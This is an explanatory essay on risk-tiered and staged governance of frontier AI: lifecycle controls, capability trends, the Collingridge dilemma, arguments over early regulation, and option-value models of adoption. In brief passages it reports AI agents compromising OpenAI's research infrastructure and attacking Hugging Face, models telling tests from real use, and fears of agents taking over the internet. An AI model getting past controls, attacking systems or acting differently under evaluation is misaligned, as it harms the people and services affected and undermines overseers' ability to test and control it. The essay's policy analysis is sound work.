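# Risk-tiered and staged governance of advanced AI that preserves its benefits

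## What frontier AI is and why its risks may rise quickly

Risk-tiered and staged governance is an approach to regulating advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in which a developer's duties grow with the danger its systems pose, and controls tighten or loosen in planned steps as evidence arrives. It aims to prevent severe harm without giving up more of the technology's benefits than safety requires. Legislators, companies and researchers have proposed many versions and disagree about how strict the rules for the highest-risk systems should be and how soon they should start.

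Most versions of risk-tiered and staged governance concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise a medical paper and plan a trip, whereas older AI systems each did one job. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are examples from 2026. No fixed number marks the frontier. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines it by what models can do and sets no minimum size or amount of training. This definition is useful because the frontier keeps changing, but a law usually needs a threshold, the measured value at which a rule begins to apply, and choosing one causes much of the difficulty in this field.

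### From training data to public release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides a model's life into six stages. In the first, developers collect and clean an immense number of examples, mostly from the internet. Rules can apply even at this stage, because developers can remove documents containing dangerous knowledge before the model learns from them.

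The next stage is pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the model through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Each time the model makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights or parameters. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used to train it. Regulators like this measure because developers can estimate it before there is a finished model to test. It captures less than it used to, because recent gains have come increasingly from later training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, concludes that rules tied only to training scale are likely to be incomplete.

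In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want, penalise the ones they don't, and run tests between rounds. Some of these tests check for dangerous capabilities. A biological evaluation, for example, may measure how much a model helps novices with biological tasks. Rules can require developers to run such tests or to give access to an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests models or reviews developers' risk assessments. Passing these tests is limited evidence of safety, because results before release do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards and models have become better at telling a test from real use.

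Developers then build the model into a product. They may add filters that block harmful requests. They may also add tools, such as a web browser, that turn the model into an agent, a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision. A rule at this stage can require a filter or limit what an agent may access.

When a model is deployed, the first user is often the company that built it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and outsiders generally see little of how developers use their models internally. A law that applies only when a model goes on sale would not cover this internal use. Some company rules apply earlier. OpenAI's safety framework (its published rules for testing models and choosing safeguards)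 requires protections during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI confined work on the model Astra to higher-security research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities.

Developers can release a model to the public in two ways. If they give customers access through their own servers, they can monitor for misuse, restrict access or withdraw the model. If they release an open-weight model, anyone can download its trained parameters and nobody can recall it. Its safeguards are also easier to remove. Rules on the developer of an open-weight model therefore have their full effect only if they apply by the time of release.

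The sixth stage is monitoring and updating, where rules can require a company to report incidents, repair faults or switch a system off. These rules matter more for agents than for chatbots because, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes, agents blur the line between testing and operation, and tests before deployment are a poor guide to what they will do. This is a practical reason to place rules at several stages, a strategy engineers call defence-in-depth. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, in deployment and after release, so that one failure does less damage.

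### The four dangers that most proposals name

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, compared twelve companies' safety frameworks. Eleven of the twelve covered biological weapons, sometimes together with chemical or nuclear ones. Nearly as many covered cyberattacks, and six covered automated AI research. Only two, from Naver and xAI, explicitly named loss of control, although others listed closely related risks such as a model copying itself across servers.

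The biological worry is that a model could give someone with modest training help with making biological weapons that previously only an expert could give. Anthropic's policy, in the version METR examined, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy such weapons. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models could provide this help. Nobody knows how much physical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still hinder an attacker with good instructions.

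Evidence about cyberattacks is firmer. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that criminal groups and state-associated attackers use general-purpose AI in their operations. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software, so restricting this capability hinders them as well as attackers.

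Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. On evidence up to December 2025, the same experts judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used to train them. This was not loss of control as defined here, because the company stopped the agents, but they had got past controls inside a leading laboratory.

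Automated AI research is dangerous mainly through its effect on the other three. If AI systems speed up the development of more capable ones, a process called recursive self-improvement, people have less time to prepare for what the new systems can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, which it describes as neither here yet nor inevitable. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in building automated researchers, argues that they could also work on safety and build defences.

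### Tiers, stages and proportionality

Risk tiers sort systems by how dangerous they are, using categories defined in advance, and each tier carries particular safeguards or duties. Driving licences work this way. A heavy lorry can do more harm than a moped, so its driver must pass a harder test.

In AI policy, a staged control is a rule or safeguard that tightens or loosens in planned steps as evidence arrives, just as a learner drives with an instructor, then alone under restrictions, then freely, possibly in the same car throughout.

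A regulator can use risk tiers or staged controls alone. A law might sort models into tiers with fixed duties, or put every new model through the same sequence of checks. Most serious proposals combine the two. Xavier's framework for public institutions handles them in separate layers. One layer classifies each use of AI by type of risk, sector and how reversible an error would be, and another sets "if-then" triggers that bring in stricter controls when a stated capability or pattern of incidents appears.

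Proportionality means that a rule should burden people no more than the risk it reduces can justify. A student with a small model should not have to commission the audits appropriate to a frontier developer, but heavy burdens are permissible where the harm would be grave. Qiao and colleagues apply similar reasoning when they recommend quickly containing frequent, fast-spreading harms, but using tests and preset capability thresholds before deployment for harms that are widespread and hard to undo.

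Keeping rules proportionate to risk is difficult because it requires an estimate of the risk, and that estimate can go out of date. A rule that fits the models available when legislators draft it may be far too light by the time it takes effect. The faster the models change, the larger this mismatch could be.

### How fast capabilities are moving

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on that index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to models that reason at length before answering.

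More direct evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal performance data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the estimate.

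The figure already matters for a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, which is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI plausibly caused the increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed this threshold. Anthropic had said only that it might do so imminently. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

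The steepest trend comes from *TasteVal*, in which Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments. They wrote eight AI research tasks and allowed 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip for each attempt. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a second model, the same in every run, writes the code, carries out the experiment and reports back. The first model then decides what to try next. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

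The main score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the computing time the model needed to reach it. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among the leading models of their day, the score doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

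Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the final work from the same runs, ignoring how much computing it took. That measure doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period and did not accelerate. So models became much faster at reaching a good result, but their best results did not improve at a matching rate. None of the 540 submissions the researchers classified contained a truly new idea. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

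What would a three-month doubling mean for a legislature? Suppose that a rule takes 18 months to apply. The value at that point is today's value multiplied by 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time. Eighteen months contain six doublings, and 2^6 = 64, so the rule meets a value 64 times higher than the one its drafters saw. The answer depends heavily on which of the TasteVal figures goes into the sum:

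| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Rise over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | Fast end of the 95% interval since December 2025 | About 1,540 times |
| 3.0 months | Central estimate since December 2025 | 64 times |
| 5.0 months | Slow end of the same interval | About 12 times |
| 14.0 months | Efficiency trend before December 2025 | About 2.4 times |
| 14.6 months | Quality of final work, whole period | About 2.4 times |

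On the central estimate, a legislature that wanted the value to rise no more than fourfold before its rule applied would have six months.

This calculation extends one trend and does not measure danger. The fast period covers less than eleven months of data, so an 18-month projection goes well beyond anything observed. A model that picks experiments 64 times as efficiently also does not make a catastrophe 64 times as likely, because danger also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and whether anyone wants to do harm with it. The calculation does show that the technology can change a great deal during a delay that sounds ordinary in lawmaking.

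Capabilities can also jump. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but gave access only to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking ability so dangerous. Sceptics suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence. It combines about fifteen tests of exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack, and finds the model roughly seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model itself and also found a step up, in a field that was already improving rapidly (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

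It is much less clear how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models at finding flaws in the first place. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. A regulatory threshold based on the number of reported vulnerabilities would therefore have reflected Anthropic's spending as well as the model's ability.

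## Whether to act early or wait for evidence

When a technology can change a great deal while a legislature drafts one rule, legislators have reason to start sooner, but they will then know less about what they are regulating. The British historian of science David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

To control a technology, a society must know what harm it does and still be able to change it. Collingridge argued that these two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. Later, once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

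Both difficulties come from the way a technology spreads. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a new technology's effects show only when firms turn it into products, sell it widely and embed it in the economy. By then people depend on it. In a 2018 essay for the Technology Liberation Front, Adam Thierer, a prominent critic of early regulation, compares late control to putting a genie back in its bottle.

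Collingridge advised societies to deal with this problem by preferring decisions that they could correct easily. He called the cost of remedying a decision that turns out wrong its "control cost". He was wary of technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Frontier AI has some of these features, since developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. The control cost of an open-weight model also rises sharply when it is released.

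The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act on limited evidence, they may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. The report recommends no policy, but it explains why the evidence is slow to arrive.

A government that simply waits for evidence will learn what companies choose to publish and what goes wrong in public. This is partly because some harms appear only in use. In one study, tuning language models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Developers also hold much of the evidence, including what went wrong in training and how their unreleased models behave. Outsiders can't easily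 reproduce the work, because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. And a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

### The argument for acting early

The argument for early action has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms from advanced AI may be irreversible.
2. Institutions that can govern it take years to build.
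3. Clear warning may come too late to build them.
4. So governments should act before the evidence is conclusive.

Some possible harms are irreversible, and an engineered pandemic is the usual example. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. But delaying a technology can also do irreversible harm. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) suggests that regulatory barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy would have prevented. That number depends on how many reactors companies would otherwise have built, which nobody can observe, but later reform cannot undo any deaths the barriers did cause. Irreversibility alone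 therefore does not favour restriction. The decision also requires comparing how large and how likely the losses are on each side, as formal models of adoption try to do.

The premise about institutions has the best support. A government that wants to test frontier models must recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to handle company secrets and obtain legal powers. Private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. Congress is also slow, and passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. This premise is a reason to hire people and build laboratories early, but not to prohibit anything early.

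Warnings about AI may come too late, since people have misread fast growth before. Winter and Bullock note that epidemiologists played down COVID-19 in early 2020, and that the International Energy Agency spent over a decade predicting that solar power would level off while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. With AI, though, some warnings have come before any catastrophe. Claude Mythos Preview drew attention to cyber risk in April 2026. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but did little economic damage. Cyberattacks vary in size, so small ones can warn people of large ones, but an engineered pandemic might come without such a warning.

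The argument for early action is strong for building capacity and guarding against irreversible steps, but weaker for broad restrictions on systems whose dangers are still unclear.

### The argument for waiting

The opposing argument is just as simple:

1. People forecast technology badly.
2. Rules that rest on bad forecasts miss their target.
3. Rules are hard to undo.
4. So governments should wait until evidence shows what needs regulating.

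The record on forecasting is poor. In the solar example, the International Energy Agency expected too little growth, and if forecasters make the same mistake about AI, waiting becomes the riskier choice. Poor forecasting is a reason to choose policies that work tolerably well under several forecasts, and doing nothing may not be such a policy.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is a good example of a rule aimed at the wrong technology. Congress worried that digital recorders would let people make perfect copies of music at home, so it required manufacturers to limit repeat copying and pay royalties on the machines and blank media. People then began copying music on personal computers, which Winter and Bullock say made the Act mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They contrast the Act with the US government's hands-off approach to the early internet, which they think looks better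 in hindsight.

The essay's two cases were chosen to make a point, so they tell us little about how often early rules fail. The stakes also differ from those in AI. A useless law on home taping wastes some money and annoys people, and the early internet offered nobody an obvious way to kill thousands of people. Waiting also had drawbacks for the internet. Amodei points out that US law still allows bulk analysis, for surveillance and policing, of data that people share with companies such as internet providers. An industry of data brokers has since grown up around that gap, as Collingridge would have predicted.

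SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. A few months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its day. The final training run for R1's base model apparently cost less than $6 million, though that figure leaves out earlier experiments and so understates the full cost. Even so, had the bill become law, R1 would have cast doubt on a threshold that looked sensible the previous summer.

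Companies have the same trouble with rules they write for themselves. Amodei writes that under a rigid list of safety requirements, items that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort (an illustrative figure) while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He says Anthropic has run into this problem several times with its own safety framework. A company can revise such a framework much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

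How hard a rule is to undo depends on its legal form. The EU AI Act lets regulators amend its annexes and procedures but fixes its core definitions. Developers are often unsure whether a modified model counts as a new one. By contrast, a proposed US rule that would have required frontier developers to report to the Commerce Department disappeared after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Legislators can also include a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless they renew it.

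A decision not to regulate can be just as hard to undo. In 2025 Congress considered a measure that, in its original form, would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Had it passed, it would have bound states to a forecast that they would not need such laws during that time.

Nuclear power does not clearly support either argument. Critics of regulation blame the rules for making reactors too expensive. Collingridge attributed much of the difficulty to the technology itself, because plants are large and specialised and have long lead times, which makes mistaken decisions slow to discover and expensive to correct. In his view, lighter regulation would not have made nuclear power flexible.

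The case for waiting is thus strongest against detailed requirements in a statute that nobody expects to be amended, and much weaker against a rule that expires or that an agency can update.

### Precaution, anticipation and permission

Suppose a company wants to release a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon, and the tests are inconclusive. Four established approaches to new technology lead to different decisions about the release.

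Under the strict precautionary principle, a developer may not release a model until it proves that the release is not dangerous. No developer could meet that burden of proof with present methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Strict precaution would therefore amount to a ban for the foreseeable future, and it leaves out any harm the ban itself might do.

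A milder version of the precautionary principle, which the European Union endorses, weighs the disadvantages of regulating against those of failing to regulate. A regulator reviewing a model would compare the chance and scale of an attack using it with what users, including medical researchers, would lose without it. The regulator might then allow release with strong filters. This approach is close to proportionality and needs the same estimates of risk.

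Some scholars avoid precise estimates by treating human extinction as an infinite cost. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, then outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept this reasoning in theory but doubt that it tells governments what to do about AI. Restricting AI development in democracies might not lower the overall risk if authoritarian states continued it. Powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so both sides of the comparison would be infinite. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives no answer, so the comparison would still require estimates of probability.

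Anticipatory governance aims to have suitable measures in place before harm occurs. Winter and Bullock describe its supporters as optimists about regulators' ability to predict technology, and object that governments have been terrible at this. The objection applies less to the research tradition that Genus and Stirling review, in which anticipation means exploring several possible futures without predicting which will happen. An agency taking this approach might prepare one response for a model that helps novices and another for a model that doesn't, then choose between them when the results arrive.

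Permissionless innovation, which Thierer advocates, would let the company go ahead. Government would enforce existing laws and help industry develop voluntary standards. This appeals to people who have watched regulators handle new technologies badly. It seems reasonable for most software, but it is hard to extend to technology with serious military uses. Winter and Bullock note that almost nobody thinks private individuals should be free to buy nuclear weapons.

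Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law defends a narrower version in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026). He wants permissionless innovation for the great majority of uses, which he calls "Boring AI", and intervention only for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". He complains that legislators act on little evidence, citing proposals in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots remind people, sometimes every hour, that they are using AI. People may learn to ignore such notices.

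The split between ordinary and frontier AI is sensible, but much depends on what counts as "proven". Developers hold most of the proof that a government would need before intervening. Frazier does ask legislators to build data-gathering and sunset clauses into AI laws, so even the case for waiting includes some legislation now.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's own proposal, published in April 2026, takes this idea much further. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to build up, at almost any expense, their ability to regulate well later. The argument has four assumptions:

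1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology that important, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
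4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

Winter and Bullock address readers who already accept that transformative AI is possible, and do not argue for it. Given that premise, their other assumptions are fairly modest. A reader who thinks AI will remain an ordinary technology can reject the argument, but if that reader is right, governments that acted on it would have lost only some public money.

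Most of the measures concern information and people. Developers would publish non-sensitive facts about their models and report sensitive ones confidentially to government, and auditors would later check whether the developers' safety plans were adequate and being followed. The law would protect employees who reported serious dangers. Governments would pay enough to attract experts, help companies protect their models from theft, and expand testing at bodies such as CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department. Agencies would write definitions that they could update. Some rules would take effect only if a stated trigger occurred.

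The central claim is that all this would place only "negligible burdens" on companies. That seems right for reporting. Winter and Bullock estimate that the abandoned Commerce Department rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, and none of those companies objected to the basic idea. The claim is less secure for audits, which are somewhat heavier even by the essay's account. Frazier notes that startups also dispute that revenue-based exemptions spare them the cost of compliance. The burden is small if legislators design the rules well and go no further, but there is no guarantee that they will do either.

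The word "radical" refers to the spending. Winter and Bullock would fund a measure even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money. With a 5% chance of success, a measure breaks even when its benefit is 20 times its cost. If the benefit is a better passage through something like the Industrial Revolution, that ratio is easy to reach. But this calculation counts only wasted money as a loss. A programme that gave officials false confidence, or that a later government abused, could leave society worse off than no programme.

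Winter and Bullock take seriously the worry that a regulator with new powers will look for reasons to use them, or that a government could turn those powers on its political enemies. They reply that elected officials must supervise the agencies, and that reporting rules and testing teams give officials little to abuse. To limit the risk of abuse, they also leave out any large expansion of emergency powers. They cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which, in their view, officials appear to be using authorities meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a domestic company.

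This reply invites a different objection, that preparation binds nobody. Suppose a well-staffed agency learns on Monday that a company will release a dangerous model on Friday. The agency knows from reports and its own expertise what is wrong, but without legal power to intervene, it can only ask the company to wait. Getting that power might require a new law from Congress, which enacts a few dozen bills a year. The harder the new powers are to abuse, the less the agency can do with them in that week.

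Conditional rules are the proposal's best answer, because legislators can pass them before an emergency and leave them inactive until a trigger occurs. But somebody must choose the trigger in advance, using the kind of forecast that Winter and Bullock distrust, and somebody must have the authority to declare that it has occurred. Radical optionality makes a later decision better informed, but it can't ensure that anyone makes that decision in time.

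### Amodei's change of position

Two months after that essay appeared, Amodei argued that preparation alone was no longer enough. His reasoning deserves attention partly because he had long advocated moving slowly. He also has a direct financial interest, since any such rules would apply to Anthropic and its competitors.

Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take or how to test for them. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because legislation risked creating pointless paperwork while missing the real threats. In 2025 the company supported transparency laws instead, so that disclosures could later guide more precise rules. As late as January 2026, according to Frazier, Amodei was urging governments to intervene "as surgically as possible" and impose the least burden necessary.

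By June, Amodei wanted binding tests. Independent bodies would examine the most capable models for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks, and government could block a model that failed. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026) describes the proposal as a departure from Anthropic's earlier focus on transparency. Amodei compared the new approach to aviation safety but still thought it too early for the sort of controls that apply to nuclear materials.

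The main change was Mythos Preview, which Amodei says "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are tools of strategic importance. Independent assessments support a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws. The June essay's claims about biology and loss of control, however, are forecasts. It says that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks may not be far behind. So Amodei had strong evidence for binding tests in one of his four areas and was asking governments to act on a forecast in the others. The case for acting early in those areas may well be right, but it depends on the premises about irreversible harm and late warning. The Hugging Face attack in July strengthened the case on autonomy.

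In September, Amodei (2026) shifted his position again in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models were then too weak to reveal much about how a dangerous system might behave, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can teach researchers a great deal, he argued, so an extra year would be more useful now than it would have been in 2023.

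This argument adds to Collingridge's dilemma by suggesting that the best moment to slow a technology comes after it has become informative and before it has become too dangerous. The interval may be short. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the July incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He also considers only what safety researchers would have done with extra time in 2023. Governments could have used it to hire staff and build testing bodies, which takes years however weak current models are.

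Critics attribute these changes to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that the proposals would bring this accusation. Strict rules could lock in Anthropic's dominance, and frightening scenarios could also serve as marketing. Anthropic had filed a draft for a stock market flotation that same month. In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but observed that Anthropic is winning the race it now wants to slow, and asked why the industry should police itself.

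One answer is that the June plan would put independent testers and government in charge of the decisive judgements and exempt small developers. It also calls for protection against political favouritism. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture, but says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In November, Amodei disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation to govern the pace of development but still rejected a halt or pause.

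A delay that costs Anthropic money is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but it doesn't refute the charge, because sincere people can also favour rules that suit them. Exempting startups doesn't help a mid-sized rival that has just crossed the threshold and must pay for the same tests as the leader. Amodei also presents coordinated pacing as a way for frontier developers to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is close to what Karpf suspects. The premises about risk can be true whoever states them, but Anthropic's interest matters more when legislators decide details such as where to set the threshold and who chooses the testers.

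## Weighing delayed benefits against irreversible harm

A strict threshold delays useful models as well as dangerous ones, and a loose one may allow harm that nobody can undo. Economists compare such losses using option value, the value of keeping a choice open while learning more. For example, a family unsure about a new city may rent for a year before buying a house. In return for the rent, they can leave cheaply if they dislike the city. Winter and Bullock's radical optionality applies the same reasoning to a government's own powers.

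### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods if everyone uses it. Nobody can tell in advance whether it is dangerous, but there is a 10% chance that it is, in which case full use also causes a one-time loss of 300.

Using the technology fully from the start brings 20 in benefits and an expected loss of 30 (10% of 300), so its expected value is -10. Never using it is worth 0. If these were the only choices, society should never use the technology.

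Now suppose that society can start at one-fifth of full scale, and that this reveals any danger before the second period. Small-scale use yields 2, and the expected loss shrinks to 6. In the second period, society moves to full use only if the technology is safe. There is a 90% chance that it is, and full use then yields 10, so the second period adds an expected 9. The whole plan is worth 2 - 6 + 9 = 5. The chance to learn before choosing makes the technology worth having, and the option value of that chance is 5 - 0 = 5.

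Testing without any use is better still if it reveals as much, because society gives up the early benefit of 2 but avoids the expected loss of 6 and keeps the 9.

Staging can also make things worse. If even small-scale use can cause the whole loss, as it might with a model that helps a single user start a pandemic, the plan is worth 2 - 30 + 9 = -19. This is worse than full use from the start, because society runs the entire risk for a fraction of the benefit. Staging also fails if society learns nothing from early use. Society would then enter the second period with the same 10% chance of losing 300 and only one period's benefit left to gain. It would sensibly decide against full use, and the trial would have a net value of 2 - 6 = -4. Staging therefore helps only when harm grows with exposure and society learns something from early use.

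The size of the possible loss matters as well:

| Plan | Loss of 100 | Loss of 300 | Loss of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full use from the start | 10 | -10 | -40 |
| One-fifth scale, then full use if safe | 9 | 5 | -1 |
| Tests without use, then full use if safe | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| One-fifth scale, if small-scale use can cause the whole loss | 1 | -19 | -49 |

With a loss of 100, full use from the start (10) beats staging (9). The same is true for any loss below 112.5, so a regulator who required stages for every technology would sometimes delay benefits for no good reason.

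The row for tests overstates their value because it assumes that they catch every danger. When a test misses one, society goes ahead with full use and ends up with 10 - 300 = -290. At a loss of 300, relying on tests is better than giving the technology up only if they catch at least 69% of dangers. That is hard to achieve with frontier models, some of which can distinguish a test from real use.

### Learning by waiting

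In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. They model many sectors that start with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors cannot switch back. They assume the damage is proportional to the new technology's productivity, because people can do more harm with a more capable tool.

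The most important assumption is that people learn about the danger simply because time passes, regardless of how many sectors use the technology, and that each year without a disaster makes them more confident that none is coming.

If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it when

N - O > μλη × [O/(ρ - gₒ) + (δ - 1)N/(ρ - gₙ)]

The left side is the immediate gain, the output N of the new technology minus the output O of the old one. The right side is the expected loss. Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracketed term is the present value of what a sector loses if it cannot switch back, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage, δ times N, exceeds the new technology's output.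 The discount rate is ρ, and the growth rates of the old and new technologies are gₒ and gₙ.

In their worked example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it becomes apparent, and a 50% chance that a sector is trapped. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. After 20 years without a disaster, its probability has fallen to about 8%, and the condition above allows only about 3% of sectors to adopt. After 40 such years, the probability is about 3%, and more than three-quarters of sectors should have switched.

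If a new technology could do great damage, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. If it grows 1.8 percentage points faster than the old one, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth makes a future disaster more damaging, and it also makes the distant benefits so large that a short delay hardly reduces them. Where the harm is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

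The decades in these examples come largely from the assumption that a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, so they are not a forecast for AI. If the average were two years, the same condition would give full adoption in just under 12 years. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the values are. The more robust finding is that companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt too early. One remedy in the paper is to let low-risk sectors choose freely whether to adopt the technology and keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

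### Learning by use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) objects to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning, which he calls "lab learning". He replaces it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using AI. The more they use it in the first of the model's two periods, the more likely they are to discover the harm.

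Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, with probability μ, a larger damage d. Without learning, society should use AI only if b exceeds μd. Now let full use in the first period reveal the truth, and let society abandon AI if it proves harmful. Full use is then worth

b - μd + β(1 - μ)b

where β is the weight on the second period. This is positive when μ is below (1 + β)b/(d + βb). (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the plus sign follows from the payoff.) If the benefit is 1, the damage 5 and β 0.9, society without learning should refuse AI at any probability of harm above 20%. With learning by use, it should accept up to about 32%. It accepts an expected loss at first because the knowledge is worth more.

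The advice changes when adoption is irreversible. People who began as optimists should slow down, because what they learn may come too late to help. Pessimists may still want a little early use to find out whether they are wrong. When the learning happens in the lab, gaining knowledge is never a reason to use AI sooner.

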